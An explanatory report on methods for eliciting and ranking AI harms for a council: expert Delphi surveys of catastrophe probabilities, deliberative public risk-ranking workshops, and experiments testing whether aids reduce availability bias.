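For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years. This let them say that a risk would probably be minor but had a small chance of being catastrophic. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three of them.

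| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
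| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Using one scale for all these harms forces some odd comparisons. Either a $1 million loss or a single death is enough for level 3, so the scale treats the two as roughly equal. At level 5, $100 billion is equivalent to a million deaths, or only $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad.

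Experts rated each risk twice. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations would make cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations | Experts who named it a top concern |
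|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competition to develop AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 21.6% or fewer |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or fewer |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%, and every risk stayed at 5% or more.

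The averages are too close to support a firm order. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and sampling error alone could explain that gap. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects differences between experts, the s²/n part of the formula, and leaves out any error they share.

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, depending on how many considered themselves knowledgeable about it. Even 34 people are enough to remove most individual error, so recruiting more experts of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. It matters more whether they had all followed the same news and read the same papers.

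The study can't show whether the rounds reduced distortion, because no control group answered the questions without feedback and the main text of the paper doesn't report how the ratings changed between rounds. Panellists' comments show that some reconsidered their ratings. One raised several ratings for overreliance, even though the group's were lower, after deciding that people stop being suspicious of AI systems that are nearly always right.

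Panellists also shared news stories in their comments. One expert supported a warning about toxic content with a link to a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots. The AI-written summaries could also add emphasis. A summary of comments on AI systems pursuing their own goals began with the worried experts, quoting one on "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", and covered the sceptics only near the end. Panellists could open the full comments, but some probably read only the summary.

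### Why overreliance ranked both 8th and 20th

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the same five years. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked 8th in these choices but 20th by average severity.

Availability could produce this kind of gap. An expert who spends a few seconds choosing three concerns may pick whatever comes to mind, whereas dividing 100 points among levels of harm takes more thought. Saeri and colleagues say the gap may reflect the salience of risks outside people's own fields. They also suggest that experts may have cared about something the severity scale didn't fully capture.

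That second explanation seems at least as plausible. The study's definition of overreliance includes weaker social ties and a loss of autonomy, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale clearly covers either. One expert described the risk as a gradual loss of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse. Someone with that worry could reasonably name overreliance as a top concern and still give it a low severity score, because the scale had no clear category for the damage. The difference between the two answers would then come from the expert's values, and correcting it would be a mistake.

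The two questions also had different respondents. All the experts could choose overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. The other 161 may have been more worried because they knew less about it, or the 111 may have had a different idea of what counts as severe.

"Concern" can also mean something other than severity. One panellist chose loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it. Having panellists choose three risks also favours those that a minority cares about strongly, while averaging counts every rating equally. If the severity scores further down the list were as close together as those at the top, a small difference could move a risk many places in the ranking.

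Saeri and colleagues have published their data, which may help narrow down the explanations. If the 111 specialists also chose overreliance often and rated it low, the gap couldn't come only from different people answering. The severity scale or the wording of the questions would be more likely causes. If mainly the other 161 chose it, salience would become more plausible, though still not certain. A better test would randomly assign experts to see a news story about overreliance before they answered.

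The council can avoid some of this confusion by asking the same people to name their top concerns and to score harms for severity. If a panellist names a harm but scores it low, the organiser can ask why. The organiser should respond differently to a panellist who keeps reading about the harm than to one who thinks the scale leaves out loneliness.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at 21% that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities to make weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". But the experts behind that estimate could also have been thinking of a $100 billion loss or a collapse of democratic norms. They weren't asked which kind of harm they had in mind, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% refers to deaths.

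Some panellists were evidently thinking of financial losses. One commented that AI-assisted scams had already passed the threshold, which they treated as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. By that measure, a "catastrophe" could consist of many ordinary frauds. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during a pilot test because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

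The baseline was also unclear. One panellist asked whether to count all harm linked to AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. They gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them from getting transplants. If those patients couldn't have got a better test, it is hard to say how many deaths the formula causes.

Vasco Grilo made a similar criticism in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a forum post about the study. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, experts might be associating AI with existing dangers because people now use it for almost everything. The study doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show whether they were. An organiser could add it by asking experts how many people will fall for scams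 of any kind, and then how many of those cases would not happen without AI.

Saeri and colleagues defend their estimates as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with those on forecasting platforms. The 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but it defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while their survey used one million. Saeri and colleagues also concede that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and they describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs, not measured frequencies.

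The percentages also can't be added together, because the risk categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures because of this overlap. The University of Queensland (2026) was less careful when it announced that experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI", which sounds like one overall estimate.

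These figures are a reason for the council to define each harm precisely before the first round. "How many residents will lose money to a fake assistant next year?" leaves much less room for interpretation than "How severe is the risk of scams?"

### Signs that the rounds are failing

The clearest warning sign is that estimates converge without new reasons. The organiser can check for this by asking everyone who changes an estimate which fact or argument persuaded them. If the council's panel narrows its range from 4–80 victims to 20–60 and people say only that they wanted to be closer to the others, the council should report the first range, because the second would make the panel look more certain than its evidence justifies.

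Several other patterns should make an organiser suspicious:

- **The extremes move but the median doesn't.** Good evidence can confirm a median, but more often it moves the whole group, as the engineer's 400 visits did.
- **Everyone cites the same case.** The organiser should treat it as one piece of evidence and ask who knows of a case that never reached the news.
- **A dissenter gives in without an answer.** If the engineer moves from 4 to 20 and nobody has questioned the 400 visits, the facilitator should put that fact to the panel again.
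- **People with one view drop out.** The organiser can compare the first-round answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed. If the lowest estimates have disappeared, the average will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.
- **The organiser keeps adding rounds to get agreement.** Rowe and Wright consider this a mistake when panellists have settled reasons for their different answers.

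If the panel still disagrees after three rounds, the council can replace the "unknown" beside fake assistants with the panel's full range, as long as the high end is no more than 100 times the low end. It can then add a sentence on what the panellists disagree about, so that residents know the figure depends on how many fakes nobody has found.

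## Structured ranking by members of the public

The council's experts can estimate how many residents a fake assistant will cheat, but they have no special authority on how much that matters compared with a leaked medical record. Residents can judge that if they have the experts' evidence and enough time to use it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that provides both. Participants read standard descriptions of a set of risks, rank the risks several times in different ways, and discuss them in a group.

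The method was a response to a problem in environmental policy. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that people had too often considered environmental risks in isolation and reacted to political perceptions of them. Many places then tried ranking risks, but *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that most of these exercises described risks in very different ways and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or repeatable.

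### How the method works

Experts first write a summary sheet for each risk. Every sheet covers the same attributes, such as average deaths per year, cost, and how much control people have over their exposure. Studies have mostly used six to 14 risks at a time, because longer lists confuse participants. A workshop on ten risks takes five or six hours.

| Step | How it should help against availability |
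|---|---|
| 1. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks privately. | Everyone has facts about every risk, including those that rarely make the news, and nobody has heard another participant's story yet. |
| 2. They rank the attributes by importance, and the organiser works out what order of risks this implies. | The question is about deaths or costs in general, so people are less likely to answer it by thinking of one recent case. |
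| 3. They compare the computed order with their own and rank the risks again. | A difference between the two prompts them to ask what else affected their ranking. |
| 4. They discuss the risks and agree on a group ranking. | They have to give reasons, which other people can challenge. |
| 5. They make a final private ranking. | Anyone who gave way to the group can go back to their own view. |

A simple way to compute the order in step 2 is to give each attribute a weight, then multiply each harm's scores by the weights and add up the results for each harm. Suppose a resident has ranked leaks first. The table shows her weights and the scores for three harms, where 100 is the highest score on the list. All the numbers are invented.

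| Attribute | Weight | Wrong benefit advice | Record shown to a stranger | Offensive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage in a year | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Damage in the worst case | 0.2 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| How hard the damage is to undo | 0.3 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **Computed score** | | **71** | **60** | **4.5** |

The computed order puts wrong advice first. The resident has to decide whether she ranked leaks first because of the news story or because of something the attributes leave out, such as the council's duty to people who have to hand over their records. She might also decide that her weights were wrong. Moving only 0.1 of the weight from total damage to how hard the damage is to undo would put leaks first, by 68 to 64. The computed order is therefore a reason for her to reconsider her ranking, but it shouldn't replace her judgment.

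Unlike the priority formula, this calculation adds its parts, so a harm can score highly for its worst case even if it almost never happens. Leaks would still score 50 if they caused no damage in a typical year. An organiser can limit this problem by including an attribute for total yearly damage, which combines frequency and severity, and checking that participants understand it.

### What the validation studies found

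The largest test involved 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) found that the order people gave directly was reasonably consistent with the order computed from the weights they gave each attribute. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Consistency and agreement were both lower for one set of risks, which the researchers describe as high-variance.

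*Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to environmental damage. In the study, 23 members of the public ranked ten hazards in an imaginary county in the American Midwest. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) tested the method on five groups of eight or nine people in China. It again found that the two kinds of ranking were consistent, and that cultural differences had no substantial effect on how well the method worked.

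In each study, participants agreed with one another more by the end. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Where the table gives a range, it covers several groups.

| Participants | Risks | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | Health and safety at a school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
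| 23 members of the US public | Environmental hazards in a county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Groups in the United Arab Emirates | Environmental risks to health | 0.17 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Five groups in China | Environmental hazards in a city | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 26 members of the US public | Threats to homeland security | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

People may have agreed more because they had learned the same facts or because they had given in to the group. In the homeland security workshops, participants' final private rankings followed the group's ranking (regression coefficient 0.66) more closely than their own first ranking (0.36). The other studies found a similar pattern. But participants rated their groups 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 for encouraging different opinions.

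The rankings themselves are better evidence of learning. Over the course of the homeland security workshops, their match with the consequences on the sheets, such as deaths per year, held steady or improved. We'd expect this if people were using the information, but it doesn't show that the information was right. If the sheets exaggerated a risk, participants would have agreed on the same mistake.

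Participants in the homeland security groups were also satisfied with the group ranking, rating their satisfaction at 4.8 out of 6 and their approval of a government department using it at 4.5. An organiser needs that support if a council is going to act on the result. But the ratings are little evidence of whether the process reduced availability bias, because people can be happy with a ranking that confirms the fears they arrived with.

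### Ranking threats to homeland security

The 26 people in those workshops ranked ten threats in autumn 2012. The researchers had reviewed over 400 reports and other publications to write the four-page sheets, which covered 17 attributes. One group met in Pittsburgh, then two met in Santa Monica, California. A facilitator reminded participants to think about the whole country instead of their own exposure.

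| Threat | By expected deaths | Overall, from final private rankings | Pittsburgh group | First Santa Monica group | Second Santa Monica group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
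| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Cyberattack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Participants ranked all four natural hazards above all four kinds of attack. They disagreed most about a nuclear explosion. Some said it was unlikely because no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others said weapons keep advancing and someone would eventually use one. The estimates on the sheet couldn't resolve this disagreement because their range was wider for this threat than for any other. The council should expect similar disagreement about AI catastrophes that have never happened.

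The workshops also provided a small test of availability, because relevant events happened around the same time. A minor cyber incident came just before the first workshop, Hurricane Sandy struck the United States between the first and second, and a chemical spill happened on the morning of the third. The researchers also compared concern about earthquakes in Santa Monica, where the risk is high, with concern in Pittsburgh, where it is low. Three of the four comparisons showed no significant difference. In the fourth, people were less concerned about chemical accidents after the spill, the opposite of what availability bias would produce, though it's unclear whether they had heard about the spill.

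With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Groups ranked hurricanes fourth before Sandy, then third and later second after it. That rise may be due to chance or a difference between cities, and a destructive hurricane is also some evidence about the risk from hurricanes. Still, these tests don't prove that the method protects people from the influence of the news.

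### Whether better information explains the difference

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) provides a stronger test, comparing the method with an ordinary survey on homeland security, given to a nationally representative panel run by RAND. It concluded that the method produced more informed rankings with less evidence of bias. However, workshop participants differ from a survey panel in more than what they have read. They have volunteered to spend most of a day on the subject, and they hear one another's arguments. The comparison therefore supports the method as a whole but can't show how much of the difference comes from the sheets.

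Terrorism seems the risk most likely to lose priority in a workshop. *Event-Driven Changes in Homeland Security Risk Perception* (Lundberg, 2026) found that concern in ordinary online surveys from 2016 rose significantly after terrorist attacks such as the Orlando nightclub shooting, and that natural hazards had a smaller effect. In *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2018), Americans gave terrorism the third-highest priority among 100 public risks. The workshop participants ranked even a nuclear attack only fifth out of ten. These rankings come from different lists and different people, so we can't use them to work out how many places terrorism moved.

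The Americans who gave terrorism such a high priority ranked it only 51st for deadliness, so the workshops probably didn't correct an exaggerated idea of how many people terrorists kill. Across the 100 risks, the correlation between their estimates of deaths and the true figures was 0.82, which suggests they were well informed in general. Value judgements about the victims and the government's role explained much more of the variation in their priorities than beliefs about how much harm a risk causes, which explained little.

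For people like these, a sheet with the number of deaths would contain little new information. If they ranked terrorism lower after reading it, the more likely explanation is that a table of deaths, injuries and costs made those considerations more prominent. That could be an improvement if the participants agree that they had neglected those considerations, or a new distortion if the sheets led them to overlook something they still care about.

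*Addressing Terror in Homeland Security Policy* (Lundberg, 2019) similarly argues that risk analyses understate the harm of terrorism when they leave out the terror it causes. The workshop sheets did include psychological damage, which partly answers this criticism. For AI harms, the equivalent might be parents' constant worry about what a chatbot says to their children. If the organiser leaves such effects off the sheets, they will have no weight in the computed order.

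### A summary sheet for wrong benefit advice

A council can't review 400 reports, and it may need fewer than 17 attributes to rank harms. When Lundberg (2025) analysed the homeland security attributes in *Characterizing Homeland Security Risk*, five combined measures (health, economic damage, damage to society, dread and the unknown) captured most of what the attributes had in common. Those groupings might not suit AI harms, but they suggest that a one-page sheet can cover a lot. The example sheet below is for wrong housing benefit advice. All its details are invented, and the frequency comes from the earlier example.

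| Attribute | Wrong advice about housing benefit |
|---|---|
| Number affected | 100 to 360 cases per 100,000 conversations, or about one year |
| Severity | Half of tenants lose £70 or less. About one in ten loses over £2,000. |
| Reversibility | The council can usually repay the money if the tenant notices within a month. It can't undo an eviction. |
| Who bears it | Tenants on low incomes, especially those with nobody to check the answer |
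| Quality of evidence | Good for frequency, from 500 random conversations. Weak for severity, from ten cases. |
| Trend | Unknown, because staff have checked only once |

Participants may pay little attention to the row on evidence. In the homeland security workshops, the quality of scientific understanding and the overall uncertainty were among the three attributes people cared about least. So it's safer to show the uncertainty in the figures themselves, as the range of 100 to 360 does, than to rely on a separate warning.

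The attribute they cared about most was the largest number of deaths in a single event. A row for the worst case would therefore probably influence residents strongly too, and would move harms with a frightening extreme up the ranking. The council could include the row for every harm, as long as it also states how likely the worst case is.

### How one example can restore the bias

The sheet also needs a short description of a case, so that residents understand what the harm is like. Suppose staff traced the ten tenants who got wrong advice and found that they had lost the following amounts: £0, £0, £20, £35, £60, £80, £110, £150, £400 and £2,300. The writer could truthfully use either of these sentences:

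- "The assistant gave a tenant the wrong deadline, and she lost £80 before she noticed."
- "The assistant gave a mother of two the wrong deadline, and she lost £2,300 and received an eviction notice."

The table above them would be identical, but the German vaccine experiments suggest that residents may rely more on the case than on the rate, so the choice of sentence could decide where the harm ranks. The effect would be worse if different people wrote different sheets. If the privacy sheet described the woman whose medical records went to a stranger and the benefits sheet described the £80 loss, the council's own sheets would reintroduce the influence of the news story.

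For every harm on the list, the writer can avoid choosing an example by ranking the known cases by damage and describing one from the middle. Here that would be the tenant who lost £60 or £80. But the middle case doesn't show how bad the rare ones are. These ten tenants lost £315.50 on average, over four times the median of £70, mostly because of one large loss. The severity row should therefore show the spread, and any calculation of total damage should use the average. When a harm has too few cases for a meaningful middle, the writer can describe it in general terms, without a particular victim.

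A harm's name can bring a story to mind. In an experiment in Pudahuel, Chile, residents ranked risks using different kinds of information. Those who saw a table of data without the hazards' names agreed with one another more than those who knew what they were ranking, although the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the format changed the rankings. An organiser could ask people to quickly rank "Harm A" to "Harm H", then reveal the names and let them revise their rankings. If a participant then moves leaks up five places, she can say whether she was thinking of last week's news or of something missing from the table.

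### Whether organisers steer the result

The most serious objection to the method is that whoever writes the sheets can influence the ranking. The organisers choose the harms, the attributes and the figures, and residents have no easy way to check them. A council that wants to keep its assistant could move a harm down the ranking by choosing a low estimate and a mild example, without writing anything false.

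Residents who receive no sheets are also influenced, because they depend on whatever the news has covered. The organiser can make its influence visible. Fischhoff (2013), who helped develop the method, recommends stating the values built into a sheet, including all relevant outcomes, and giving readers a way to reach the detailed evidence. He also recommends testing sheets on readers until they work, and letting people see how the results change with different assumptions. The council could ask the company that supplies its assistant and a tenants' group to review every sheet, then publish any objections it didn't accept.

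Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argued in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that decision makers need not only the ranking but also an account of where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. They also warned that good sheets take a lot of work and intensive review. A council with little money would do better to write eight careful sheets than 24 hurried ones.

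### Whether a small panel can represent the public

The homeland security participants were not representative of Americans. Most answered online advertisements that offered $100, and 17 of the 26 had a university degree. No one over 40 with only a high school education applied. People who can give up most of a day for $100 may also differ from other Americans in ways the study did not record.

A poll measures what the public thinks now, while a workshop shows what some members of the public conclude after studying the evidence. A council that wants to announce what "residents" think still needs a representative panel, which is easier to recruit from a small population, such as a town or the staff of one agency, than from a whole country. The council could invite residents at random, pay for childcare and hold places for groups that rarely volunteer. Some researchers have also built information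 and trade-offs into surveys, which can reach a representative sample but don't let participants discuss the issues.

Running several groups also shows how much the rankings depend on who takes part. The three homeland security groups produced broadly similar rankings, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88, but a nuclear explosion came first in one group, third in another and sixth in the last. If the researchers had held only one workshop, they might have reported a nuclear explosion as the public's greatest concern or as a middling one.

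The average ranks of several neighbouring threats were too close to separate, so the individual rankings supported three broad levels of concern better than an exact order from one to ten. The council could also present its results as broad levels. If every group puts both wrong benefit advice and leaks in the top level, the council can use that result even if the groups disagree about which comes first.

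## Testing whether the procedure reduced the distortion

If leaks fall from first place to third after the council gives residents the table of rates and the reflection questions, that doesn't show that the procedure worked. The residents may have learned that leaks are rare, but they may also have guessed that the facilitator wanted leaks ranked lower, or the news coverage may have ended in the meantime.

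A change in people's views doesn't show that the views have improved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event, and their average estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points, and by 12 points among those who had known only a little about the subject. Nobody knows the true probability, so these shifts can't show whether anyone's estimate became more accurate. Richards and colleagues describe a study in which undergraduates used the AI Incident Database in class and came to see AI harms as more urgent. Given what the database leaves out, their priorities could have become more distorted.

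Answering the same questions twice also gives people practice. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a study of software design, criticises an earlier experiment because its students may have learned from the first test rather than from the workshop that followed. A control group that answers twice without the aid would deal with this problem, but Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts had no such group.

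### Three tests

If a procedure reduces distortion, people's frequency estimates should become more accurate, and an irrelevant story should affect their rankings less. Their value weights should stay about as stable as before, unless people can give a reason for changing them.

The accuracy test needs harms with well-measured rates, such as errors in a random sample of conversations or crashes per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues note that a single authoritative source rarely exists for AI harms, so the council may have only three or four such harms to use. It should leave them out of the table it shows residents, because otherwise residents could answer correctly just by reading the table.

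A ranking's low agreement with incident counts doesn't show that availability bias distorted it. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared a ranking of security risks by about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 labelled incidents. Agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident-based ranking. In this attack, someone slips instructions into the text that a model reads. Lambros and Wilson suggest that it produces few public incidents because companies actively defend against it, so the practitioners may have been right to worry about it.

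The story test needs a story that adds no relevant information. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told people about a patient whose result was already in the statistics. The council could similarly describe a leak that its table already counts. But residents who don't see the table would learn from the story that leaks happen, which is evidence, so everyone should read one plain sentence reporting the leak and the damage it did. The vivid version can then add the victim's name and her reaction to the news. Afterwards, the organiser can ask participants whether those details should affect the ranking.

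To test value weights, the organiser has to know how much people's answers vary anyway. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that surveys usually ask about moral preferences only once, which makes sense only if the answers are stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

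The council could repeat a few choices in the same way, such as the choice between one leaked medical record and five tenants each losing a month's benefit. If 12% of answers change among people who received no aid and 13% among those who received it, the aid probably hasn't changed their values. If 30% change with the aid, the organiser should find out why. Some people may have thought more carefully, which Keswani and colleagues would count as a legitimate change. Others may have become tired. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, so even someone who gives stable answers may have stopped weighing everything they care about.

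### A two-by-two experiment

The story test works best as an experiment with four groups. The organiser randomly decides who reads the vivid story and, separately, who receives the aid. The table shows invented results for the share of people in each group who rank leaks first.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 30% | 30% |
| Story | 50% | 38% |
| **Effect of the story** | **20 points** | **8 points** |

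The aid has reduced the effect of the story by 12 points, or 60% of the original 20. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction:

interaction = (50 − 30) − (38 − 30) = 12 points

All four groups are necessary because testing only people who read the story can't show whether the aid reduced the story's effect. Suppose 50% of those people ranked leaks first without the aid and 38% did with it. If the aid also lowered the share from 30% to 18% among people who read no story, the story would have added 20 points with or without the aid. The aid would have made leaks less of a priority for everyone without reducing the story's effect.

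The interaction combines the random error of four percentages, so it needs a large sample. If p is the share in each group and n is the number of people per group, then:

standard error = √(sum of p × (1 − p) ÷ n over the four groups)

With 400 people per group, the standard error is √(0.9056 ÷ 400), or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

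| People per group | Total | 95% interval for the 12-point interaction | Chance of detecting a true 12-point interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | −7 to 31 points | 24% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 3 to 21 points | 71% |
| 1,600 | 6,400 | 7 to 17 points | Over 99% |

With 100 people per group, the same percentages wouldn't establish whether the aid helped, because they would be compatible with an interaction of −7, which would mean that the aid made the story more influential. Even with 400 per group, the share of the effect that the aid removed could be from about 17% to 93%, so an organiser shouldn't advertise "60%" without the range. Detecting the interaction with 80% probability requires about 500 people per group.

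Few councils could recruit 2,000 people, and none should show a distorting story to the residents whose ranking it plans to use. It makes more sense for several councils, or a national agency, to test a shared procedure on a separate sample.

### What similar experiments have found

Line and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 1,539 people. Everyone read that an injection had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some also saw the result as a grid of 100 icons, and some read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued.

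Jamie's story lowered people's ratings of the treatment's effectiveness by 1.49 units on the statistical model's scale, and the icons raised them by 1.02. The interaction between the story and the icons was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.47. The icons moved people's answers towards the statistics, but the story had as much influence with the icons as without them. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the icons would have removed only about a third of the story's effect.

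The first study by Fagerlin and colleagues had a more encouraging result. When people read the cure rates as text, 41% chose bypass surgery after a representative set of patient stories and 20% after an unrepresentative one. With a pictograph and a quiz, the figures were 38% and 44%, and the difference was not significant. Differences between the stories may explain why the two experiments had different results. The unrepresentative set gave a false impression of how often each treatment worked, which a picture of the true rates can correct. Jamie's story made a failure vivid without misstating any rate. A news story about one leak may both make the leak vivid and give a false impression of how often leaks happen.

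An aid can also change a story's effect in an unexpected direction. Janssen, Goldwater and colleagues found in *The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence* that medical students became less willing to prescribe a drug when a positive anecdote about its side effects came with a visual aid such as an icon array. The council should therefore test its table on people like its residents.

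The closest evidence on reflection prompts comes from *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, people who read five factual posts about adult ADHD then rated their own inattention higher than did people who read about other conditions. Exaggerated posts had no significant effect, partly because readers found them hard to relate to or believe. An organiser who tests the procedure with an outlandish story could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that the procedure protects people.

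In the second experiment, 100 people read the factual posts and then assessed themselves with one of four methods.

| Method (25 people each) | Rise in inattention score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2.20 | Yes |
| Chatbot | 0.96 | Yes |
| Chatbot that asked for evidence | 0.76 | No |
| Chatbot that asked when the symptom did not occur | 0.32 | No |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of prompt corrected the overestimate. But a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another don't show that the groups differ. The published test statistics imply that the rise was 1.4 points smaller with the evidence prompts than with the questionnaire, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 3.4. Everyone in the study had read the posts, so we can't tell whether the prompts would have lowered scores just as much among people who hadn't.

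People who used the prompts reported significantly less influence from the posts than those who filled in the questionnaire. This is only weak evidence that the prompts reduced the distortion, because people are poor judges of their own bias, as the study of national risk analysts found.

### Choosing the measures

For accuracy, the organiser can use the signed error on a logarithmic scale:

signed error = log₁₀(estimate ÷ true number)

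A score of 0 means the estimate is exactly right, +1 means it is ten times too high, and −1 means it is ten times too low. Suppose a resident thinks the assistant leaks 10 records a year and gives wrong advice 20 times a year, when the true figures are 1 and 200. Her scores are +1 and −1, which average to 0 and make her look accurate. The organiser should therefore report the scores for each harm separately, along with the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs.

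The gap of 2 between her two errors means that she has overestimated leaks a hundredfold relative to wrong advice. But people tend to overestimate rare harms whether or not they are in the news, so a fairer test of availability compares a well-publicised harm with an obscure one that is about as common. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the organiser also has to decide beforehand how to treat an estimate of "none", for instance by counting it as half a case.

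Kendall's tau measures how well the order of a person's estimates matches the true order:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Eight harms make 28 pairs. If a resident moves the rarest harm to the top and leaves the rest in order, seven pairs are wrong and tau is (21 − 7) ÷ 28 = 0.5. Swapping the two most common harms gives 0.93, and so does swapping the two rarest, though only the first mistake changes which harm the council thinks is most common. Lambros and Wilson found a tau of about 0.87 between the rankings from two ways of combining their expert and incident data, though the two rankings put different risks first. Tau also doesn't reflect how much the harms differ in frequency, so swapping two adjacent harms lowers it by the same amount whether one is twice or 200 times as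 common as the other.

The final ranking of priorities depends on values, so it has no correct order and neither measure can score it. The interaction still applies, because it only measures whether an irrelevant story changed the ranking. But an aid that persuaded everyone to put leaks last would score perfectly on it, even if leaks were common and serious.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the story raises the share of people who rank leaks first from 30% to 50% without an aid, and from 10% to 20% with one. In percentage points, the aid halves the story's effect. But the story multiplies the odds of ranking leaks first by 2.33 without the aid and by 2.25 with it, so the aid barely changes the effect on that scale. The organiser should choose a scale before collecting data and report the results on both.

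Frequency and severity also need separate questions. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites a study in which stories made harmful side effects seem less likely but more severe. In a single ranking, those two changes could cancel out, making it look as if the stories hadn't affected people's judgments. Hoes and Gilardi added questions on likelihood and impact after realising that their original question about AI's capability might mix the two.

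### False signs of success

Less disagreement among residents after the procedure doesn't by itself show that the procedure reduced the distortion, because a shared error also produces agreement. Ten of the council's twelve residents ranked leaks first in the week of the news story, and they might have disagreed more if they had never read the story.

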